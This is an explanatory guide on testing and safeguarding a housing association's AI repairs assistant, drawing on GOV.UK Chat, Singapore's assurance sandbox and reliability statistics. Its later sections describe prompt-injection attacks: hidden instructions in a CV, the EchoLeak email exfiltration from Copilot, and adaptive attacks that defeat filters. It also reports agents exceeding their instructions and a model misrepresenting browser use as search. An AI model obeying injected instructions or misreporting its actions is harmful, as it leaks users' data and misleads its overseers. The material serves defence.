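Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87, when models were given no examples, although its answers contained nearly 17 more claims on average than the official ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an answer can score 0.87 only if the official text supports at least 77% of its claims. If the official answer had 12 facts and the model made 29 claims, about 22 of those claims would need support from the 12 facts. Some claims could restate the same fact, but human reviewers rarely found such overlaps. The judge, a small Llama model, was probably marking claims as supported when the official answer did not contain them. Majithia and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge and people on a sample of 100 outputs, but give no agreement rate. They warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers, because it was also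 one of the models tested.

The association can check its own judge before relying on it:

1. Take 200 answers that nobody used when writing the judge's instructions.
2. Have two members of staff mark each one pass or fail, with a reason, without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Have them settle their disagreements, and record how often they disagreed.
4. Run the judge on the same answers.
5. Count its mistakes separately for good and bad answers.
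6. Read every disagreement, revise the instructions and repeat the check on fresh answers.

Suppose the results are these:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff pass** | 176 | 4 |
| **Staff fail** | 12 | 8 |

The judge agrees with staff on 184 of the 200 answers (92%), only slightly more than the 180 (90%) it would match by passing every answer. It missed 12 of the 20 bad answers, and its verdicts would put the assistant's accuracy at 94%, when the staff figure is 90%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement while allowing for chance. Given how often each side passed answers, chance alone would produce 85.2% agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or about 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

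An imperfect judge can still save work if the association corrects for its errors. Staff agreed with 176 of the judge's 188 passes, and they would have passed four of the 12 answers it failed. If the judge later passes 90% of a much larger batch, a better estimate of the accuracy is:

0.90 × 176/188 + 0.10 × 4/12 ≈ 0.88

This works only while new answers resemble the 200 that staff marked, so the association should repeat the check when the model, the documents or the tenants' questions change. It should also have people read every answer about an emergency, because a judge that misses 12 out of 20 bad answers can't be relied on for those.

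### Trying to make it fail

Testing with ordinary questions shows little about how the application responds to people who want to misuse it. GDS carried out red teaming with the AI Security Institute and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, and used the findings in designing both guardrails. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic also worked on the guardrails and the red teaming.

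During the two public pilots, GDS recorded 508 jailbreak attempts and reported that it had blocked them all. This is encouraging, but GDS did not explain how it had identified the attempts. If it mainly counted those its guardrails had flagged, the total might omit subtle attempts that got through. According to DSIT's more cautious record, the Institute's assessment and a separate security check both found the system resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

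Red teamers do better when they know how an application works. In Singapore, the British firm Advai tested a scam-checking service that worked in several steps, and refined its attacks once it knew what each step passed to the next. The association can give its testers the system prompt and the list of tools. Their attacks should include prompt injection through instructions hidden in tenants' photographs and documents.

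Changi Airport's project tested whether its public chatbot would produce harmful content or refuse reasonable requests. PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to draw out harmful content in six areas. Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to define types of traveller, generated large numbers of realistic questions for them, and checked the answers for invented facts, offensive content and needless refusals. The testers measured needless refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. That figure should accompany any jailbreak result, because a chatbot could resist every jailbreak by refusing all requests, including legitimate ones.

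### Moving from a pilot to a launch

A pilot shows what people ask when they choose their own questions. The Government Digital Service ran two, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app over four weeks.

GDS used several methods because each could miss things. In the web pilot, it watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, analysed 576 survey responses and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. It found that some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not confidently answer, so they received no answer. A test set written by staff could easily have missed this problem, because people who know the subject tend to ask clear questions. GDS then had the chatbot ask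 a clarifying question when the user's question was ambiguous.

Percentages can obscure how small a sample is. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, and 33 and 29 people out of 45 would round to those percentages.

Where mistakes could injure someone, deployers can run a simulation before the pilot. Great Ormond Street Hospital tested an AI scribe in outpatient consultations with actors as patients, and published the results in 2024. Assessors scored the notes with an established instrument for judging clinical letters. Notes written with the scribe scored higher than those clinicians wrote in the usual way, and consultations were 26.3% shorter on average. Using actors lets testers check the notes against a known script, including details such as a drug allergy that should be recorded. But real patients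 interrupt, mumble and bring relatives, so the hospital still needed trials in ordinary clinics to learn how the scribe would perform there.

### What GOV.UK Chat's figures show

GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot now answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers given, about 79 out of 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

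GDS credits its data scientists and better models for the improvement. The public record has several gaps that a deployer should avoid in its own report.

| What GDS published | What an assurer would still want |
|---|---|
| 90% accuracy across all topics | Accuracy for each topic, and the number of errors that could cost someone money |
| A rise from 76% | Whether both figures used the same questions and marking rules |
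| Marking by experts and automated tools | How often the two agreed |
| An 88% answer rate | Which people and questions went without an answer |
| A higher score than consumer AI assistants | The comparison itself |
| Red teaming by the AI Security Institute | The findings |

GDS sensibly keeps its test questions private, but this means outsiders cannot repeat the test. The app pilot ran on TestFlight, Apple's system for testing apps, so it did not include Android phones. Computer Weekly later reported that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers. GDS relies on those links to let people check the answers.

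GDS made the chatbot available without publicity on 26 March 2026. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, with the "same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. If all 15,000 questions were in scope and the chatbot answered 88% of them with 90% accuracy, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate. Government Digital Service's later progress reports, *GOV.UK app* (July 2026) and *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), give no new accuracy figure. In October, Amazon withdrew the model version named in DSIT's record, so results measured on that version may not describe the current service.

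The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, an outside body that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the live chatbot on tax in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. But it said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. It can, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value.

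It also told someone with a £33,000 pension "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is wrong if other income takes the person above £35,000. The answer then suggested checking total income, but a reader might stop at "No". LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. Which? also found omissions. For example, an answer about rental income explained the £1,000 allowance but not that landlords must choose between it and their actual expenses.

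These tests are too small to overturn GDS's figure, and an average of 90% across all topics is compatible with a lower score on tax. But they show why a deployer should publish results by topic, and why a warning to check the source has limits. In a September 2026 UK survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of people trusted information from language models at least somewhat on subjects including public services, legal matters and health. A pilot should therefore measure how many people open the links. GDS's five headline findings include that users liked the links, but not how often they followed them.

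### Watching live use

GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. The association needs a similar system, but its staff should also read a random sample of conversations, perhaps 50 a week, because automated monitoring finds only the kinds of problem that somebody expected. Staff should record the two sets of results separately. If 30 of 200 flagged answers are wrong, that 15% is a poor estimate of the error rate for ordinary answers, because the software selected those 200 for signs of a problem.

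Complaints are an even less reliable guide, since a tenant who is wrongly told that the landlord won't fix a window may believe it. The association can look for such errors in its other records. An engineer's job sheet shows whether a leak was as minor as the assistant classed it. If a tenant rings the office an hour after using the assistant, the answer may not have helped. If staff keep changing the priority the assistant gives to electrical faults, they have found an error that belongs in the test set.

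Singapore's pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, but they do not amount to regulatory approval (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026), and Singapore had announced a scheme to accredit the testers. One lesson from a customer service chatbot that had to avoid local religious, racial, royal and political sensitivities was that deployers can't copy guardrails from one setting to another (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). The association should expect to retest its guardrails if it extends the assistant from repairs to rent.

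### The failures that application tests catch well

Application tests are good at finding wrong answers because these errors occur in ordinary use and are visible in the output, and someone at the association knows the right answer. A tester can see that an emergency number is wrong without understanding the model. Off-topic replies are even easier to find, because the statement of intended use defines the topic.

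Omissions take more work to detect, because an incomplete answer can read well, as the one about rental income did, and a marker who sees only the answer may pass it. A marker can find the gap by checking the answer against the list of required facts. GDS scores completeness separately from accuracy, and SoftServe's added check of the extracted facts could reveal a missing polyp count even when the summary read well.

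The association can detect uneven quality between groups only if its test set has enough questions from each group and it reports each group's results separately. Suppose 450 of its 500 questions are in English and 50 are in Polish. The assistant answers 423 of the English questions correctly (94%) and 37 of the Polish ones (74%). The overall score of 92% doesn't show that Polish speakers get a wrong answer about one time in four. In the Singapore sandbox, Vulcan tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, because staff use all four. The association could likewise test its assistant in Polish and with the short, misspelt messages that people send from their phones during an emergency such as a leak.

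## What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose the housing association sends its assistant 300 messages about emergencies, and it handles every one correctly. The assistant may never fail on such messages, but one that failed once in 500 would also pass all 300 more often than not. A clean run can therefore set an upper limit on how often failures happen, depending on the number of tests, but it can't show that they never happen.

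### How to work out the limit

If the assistant fails a proportion p of the time, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, testers take as their limit the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

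Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. With more than about 30 tests, the formula gives a limit very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the association's 300 messages, the limit is 1%.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper limit. It means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would be clean. The chance that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

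A clean run is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of 520 tests without a failure. Suppose a tester starts out thinking the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The clean run is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so the tester should now be 93% sure the rate is 0.5%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run should leave the tester only 56% sure of the lower one.

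### The 508 blocked jailbreaks

The Government Digital Service reported blocking 508 jailbreak attempts in GOV.UK Chat's two pilots. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/508), or about 0.59%, which is one success in 170 attempts. Guardrails that let through one attempt in 1,000 would have had a 60% chance of blocking all 508.

Even 0.59% is too generous, because most members of the public are not skilled attackers. In November 2024, as the first pilot began, GDS said that its own skilled testers had jailbroken the chatbot. It had since strengthened the guardrails, but acknowledged that a jailbreak was still possible.

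The attempts probably also repeated one another, since people copy well-known tricks. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. If the 508 attempts came in groups of ten with ρ at 0.1, they would count as about 267 independent tests, and the limit would rise to roughly 1.1%. If every attempt in a group always had the same result, they would count as only 51 tests, and the limit would be nearly 6%.

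Determined attackers also adapt, reading each refusal and rewording the next request. A hundred such messages make up one long attempt, which Kaur would count as a single trial. After launch, an attacker can take as long as necessary and then publish the wording that worked.

Finally, the 508 may leave out attempts that succeeded without anyone noticing. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check for jailbreaks is itself a call to a language model that returns a pass or a fail. If GDS took its count from that check, the count included only the attempts the check caught, so a perfect record was guaranteed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. For the association's assistant, the weekly random sample of conversations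 helps to answer the equivalent question.

In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the October 2025 pilot had prevented every attempt to get round its safeguards (Parallel Parliament). The minister didn't say how many attempts there were, so nobody could calculate an upper limit on the success rate. The association would do better to report that it detected no successes in a stated number of attempts, and to say who made them and how it checked.

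### The margin around a 90% score

When some tests fail, the result is a score with a margin on either side. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy came from 1,338 answers, the 95% margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/1,338) ≈ 0.016

GDS reviewed 1,338 answers to in-scope questions in the app pilot, but does not state in its published account that the 90% came from them. If the 90% did come from them, the true figure would probably lie between 88.4% and 91.6%. If it came from 200 answers, the margin would be 4.2 points either way.

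This margin covers only chance in which questions were sampled, not mistakes in marking. It is wider for a single topic because there are fewer answers. If 60 of the answers were about tax and 90% of those were right, the margin for tax would be 7.6 points.

### What stronger claims cost

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate needs ten times as many clean tests.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate with 100,000 queries a day |
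|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1 every ten days |

The last column multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate, which is also how *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates risk at scale. If the association's assistant gets 200 queries a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will happen about every seven weeks. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, so the study repeats the calculation, first counting only harmful answers, then adding failures to refuse, and then adding gibberish.

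Testing can easily miss a rare fault. If one input in a million triggers it, the chance that it appears in 30,000 random tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^30,000, or about 3%. In a service with 100,000 queries a day, the same fault would appear about once every ten days.

Large tests are usually expensive because of the marking. At a minute per answer, 30,000 answers take 500 hours, and three million would take one person about 30 years. An automated judge is faster, but the one in the association's trial caught only eight of 20 bad answers. Because that judge would miss 60% of any failures, 30,000 answers without a reported failure would support a limit on the failure rate of 1 in 4,000, not 1 in 10,000. A single confirmed failure in 30,000 tests would also weaken the limit, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

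A skilled attack can provide evidence more efficiently. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. It is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one, so its failure against the association's assistant would be evidence that the assistant is strong. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign, if weak systems failed on one prompt in 1,000 and strong ones half as often. But if the campaign also broke 85% of strong systems, the ratio would be only 1.5. The association therefore needs to know how good its testers are, and it could find out by asking them to attack a copy of the assistant that has a known weakness.

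### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. But software often fails in runs, as it did when a fault at Anthropic kept sending the same users to the wrong servers. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that includes the chance of one failure following another.

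Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time overall, but after a failure, the next answer also fails 90% of the time. Its failures would come in runs of about ten, separated by long gaps. It would pass 300 consecutive tests 73% of the time, compared with 5% if the failures were independent. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. The association can reduce the problem by spreading its tests over different days, times and topics.

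The formula also assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts in the sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real queries. A clean run on such prompts therefore can't set a limit for everyday use. Because the real queries were mostly ordinary, the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. The association could make the same mistake by building its test set from summer calls, which would include few about frozen pipes.

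The system must stay the same, too. The design record *Output guardrails* shows that the developers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o to check answers in GOV.UK Chat's live pilot, whereas the latest version of the chatbot runs on Claude. GDS gives one total for both pilots, so the 508 attempts may not all have been tested against the same guardrails. If only 100 of them were tested against the current ones, the limit for those would be about 3%. Strictly, any change to the model, instructions or documents restarts the count, which is another reason to pin the version and watch for drift.

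### Forecasting failures that testing has not yet found

A simple count of failures ignores how close each prompt came to causing one. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to predict failures in larger samples. The method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works as follows:

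1. Collect perhaps 1,000 prompts of the kind expected in use.
2. Estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, either by asking it many times or from the model's likelihood scores for each token.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, and fit a line showing how the worst probability grows with the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

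Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a bad answer 0.01% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −9.21 and −6.91, so the second is three-quarters of the first. The method assumes this ratio stays the same for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The next logarithms are then −5.18 and −3.89, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce a bad answer 0.56% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

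Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1% the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

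The researchers tested forecasts for samples at most about 1,000 times larger than the original, and they assumed that prompts in deployment would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt. Most of the experiments relied on token likelihoods, which many APIs withhold. A deployer can submit each prompt repeatedly instead, but this took the researchers at least a million answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method intended to reduce that number by submitting each prompt five times and using the results to predict which prompts deserve more attempts.

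*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that OpenAI has since taken. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

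When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Its estimated rates were typically within a factor of two of the actual rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

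The method can't find failures much rarer than the sample allows. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Their data also left out API traffic, so the results are weak evidence about products that other companies build. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but when the researchers tried this, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The housing association has better data in its own past conversations. Before it moves to a new model, it can remove personal details from a few thousand of them, replay them and have staff compare the old and new answers.

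Some newer methods search for rare failures more efficiently by using signals from inside the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use these signals to concentrate sampling on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses internal signals, and finds that an existing method tends to overestimate the rarest risks. Customers of a closed model can't use either approach without the vendor's help.

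### Why very high reliability is beyond testing

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Aviation rules, for example, called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could prove about software that had to be that reliable. They considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no other evidence about it. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

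t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To give it an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that nearly all the confidence would have to come from it. In one of their examples, an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can justifiably claim it has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if they already gave it a 46% chance before the test.

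"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) questions whether anyone could justify near-certainty that complex software will not fail. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, that record alone gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, far short of near-certainty. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running two of them helps less than it seems. Combining all this evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one thousands of times stronger.

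A deployer of a closed model has even less evidence to add to a run of passed tests. It can't inspect the design, and a new version may differ from the last in ways the deployer can't see, so a good record with the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to use partial evidence without overstating it. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, then calculate the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing this caution can require. To be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests correctly, an assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602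 failure-free tests, while one who commits to only a rough version of the same beliefs needs 46,861.

After a fault is fixed, the more cautious rule, from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference, rather than start counting again from zero. In the less cautious version of the example, one failure raises the total required from 4,602 tests to 9,229. The association could apply the same rule when it rewrites an instruction after a bad answer, because the new wording may cause a different mistake.

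Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it still held. They denied having set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had allowed far more simulated tests, but this raised the question of whether the test equipment and the marking could be trusted. The association would face the same question if it let its unreliable judge mark 30,000 answers.

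Their 1993 paper also described avoiding the problem by designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. UK nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

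## Limiting the harm a model failure can do

The designers of those nuclear plants could accept imperfect software because a separate system would act if the software failed. A deployer can plan for a closed model in the same way. It can't verify the model, but it decides which records the model reads, which actions the application carries out and who can switch it off. The housing association can therefore assume the model will produce the worst possible output and build the application so that the result is tolerable. For example, an application with no way to make payments can't send one, whatever the model outputs.

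### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

Most software keeps instructions and data apart, but early websites often built SQL database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. An attacker who typed part of a command could read or delete the records, which programmers call SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by defining the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database never treats that text as an instruction.

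Prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection, because a language model receives the whole prompt as one stream of text. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Developers can label the CV as data and train models to ignore instructions inside it, which makes the attack harder, but nothing forces the model to treat the CV only as data.

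David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Because this weakness may never go away, David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. David C also warns buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection. A filter that blocks known phrases is weak because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

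### A leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside the organization could make Copilot disclose confidential information. The employee only had to later ask Copilot a question that led it to read the email, without clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack on Copilot got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links in answers and a restriction on loading outside content. Copilot couldn't send emails, but the software that displayed its answer automatically sent the information to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the fault in May, before researchers published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

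Read-only access can therefore still do harm. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, warns against combining private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The repairs assistant needs some private data and has to read what tenants send, so the association should remove the third. The assistant's web page could display answers as plain text and load nothing from other sites. The tenant in the conversation might also be the attacker, so the assistant should be able to read only that tenant's records.

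### Deciding what the assistant may touch

David C estimates the damage by imagining that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The association can do this one tool at a time.

| Task | What ordinary code allows | Worst result if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a visit | Reading the diary entries of the tenant who has logged in | The tenant gets a wrong date |
| Book a visit | Free slots only, and two open bookings per tenant | Wasted visits |
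| Change a job's priority | Raising it; only staff can lower it | A false emergency delays a real one |
| Cancel a visit | Cancelling once the tenant presses a button to confirm | The tenant presses without reading and loses the visit |
| Order a contractor | Up to £150 a job and £1,500 a day; staff must approve anything more | £1,500 a day of unnecessary work |
| Refund rent | Nothing, because there is no such tool | The assistant wrongly promises a refund |

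The application must take the tenant's identity from the login rather than from the model's output, where an injected instruction could supply another tenant's number.

The code that enforces these limits is short and sits outside the model, so the association can check it much more thoroughly than it can check the model. A programmer can read every line, and a tester can submit orders for £150, £150.01 and minus £150, and then ten orders at once, which can get past a badly written daily limit. But a mistake in the code or a forgotten tool can give the model a power nobody intended.

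Spending limits also let the association calculate how much a fault could cost. Suppose staff check contractor orders every weekday morning. A fault that starts after Friday's check could use up the allowance on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and early on Monday, a total of £6,000. If that is too much, the association can add a weekly limit or have someone check at weekends.

In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on agents, published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and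 uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, having agents stop and ask a person when the situation is uncertain, and keeping a way to return to an earlier working version. They also say agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to their own logs.

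The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. It plans to replace this with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, then give each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions that will do the job, and network access only to approved addresses. The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone or on the safeguards built into a model.

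The organisation must also be able to shut the agent down at once, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping its program. The association could cancel the passwords the assistant uses for the diary and the ordering system, which would work even if the assistant's software had stopped responding to commands. Tenants' messages would then go to the telephone team. Staff should practise the shutdown on an ordinary working day, timing how long the assistant takes to stop and how long tenants wait for a person. They also need a list of recent bookings and orders so they can undo the wrong ones.

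Logs can give early warning of an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their method, so failed tool requests may be a sign of an attack in progress. If the code refuses five contractor orders from one conversation, a staff member should read that conversation the same day.

### Filters and hard limits

A filter makes harm less likely by detecting some malicious inputs or bad outputs. A hard limit, such as the £150 limit on orders, makes a particular action impossible whatever the model outputs, provided the code works.

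Filters often look stronger in tests than they are, because the tests use a fixed list of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One of these marks certain text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside material, and another repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that two commercial-style filters, PromptGuard and Model Armor, failed against more than 90% of adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so a casual attacker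 would succeed less often.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, working as a programming agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so the model did resist some attacks repeatedly. But a 63% success rate is far too high if one success could empty a bank account.

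Newer models resist simple attacks better, so adding a filter can reduce their usefulness more than it improves security. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without any added defence. A filter called PIGuard cut that to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The same experiments support giving agents narrow tasks. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

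Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of hard limits for agents. It works roughly like this:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When a step needs information from an outside document, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it.
4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and with who may see it.
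5. Before any action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules.

Suppose a tenant asks the assistant to book the date suggested in a contractor's letter. Because the program is written before the letter is read, a hidden sentence in the letter can't add a step that emails out the tenant list, but the letter can still supply a false date.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the kinds of injection attack it was designed to stop succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) also recorded no successful attacks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but CaMeL more than halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. The loss in task completion therefore depends heavily on the model.

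How well a fixed plan works also depends on the job. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, which suits a design that fixes the plan first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain useful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work, and CaMeL was among those that lost much of their usefulness. This is a serious objection to fixed plans for a general office assistant, but it matters less to the housing association because booking a repair takes the same few steps each time.

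A lighter design, Progent, checks each tool request against a list of rules, and a deployer can add it without rebuilding the agent. It reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, a language model writes some of its rules, and Li and colleagues found that agents using Progent completed far fewer tasks when they had many tools.

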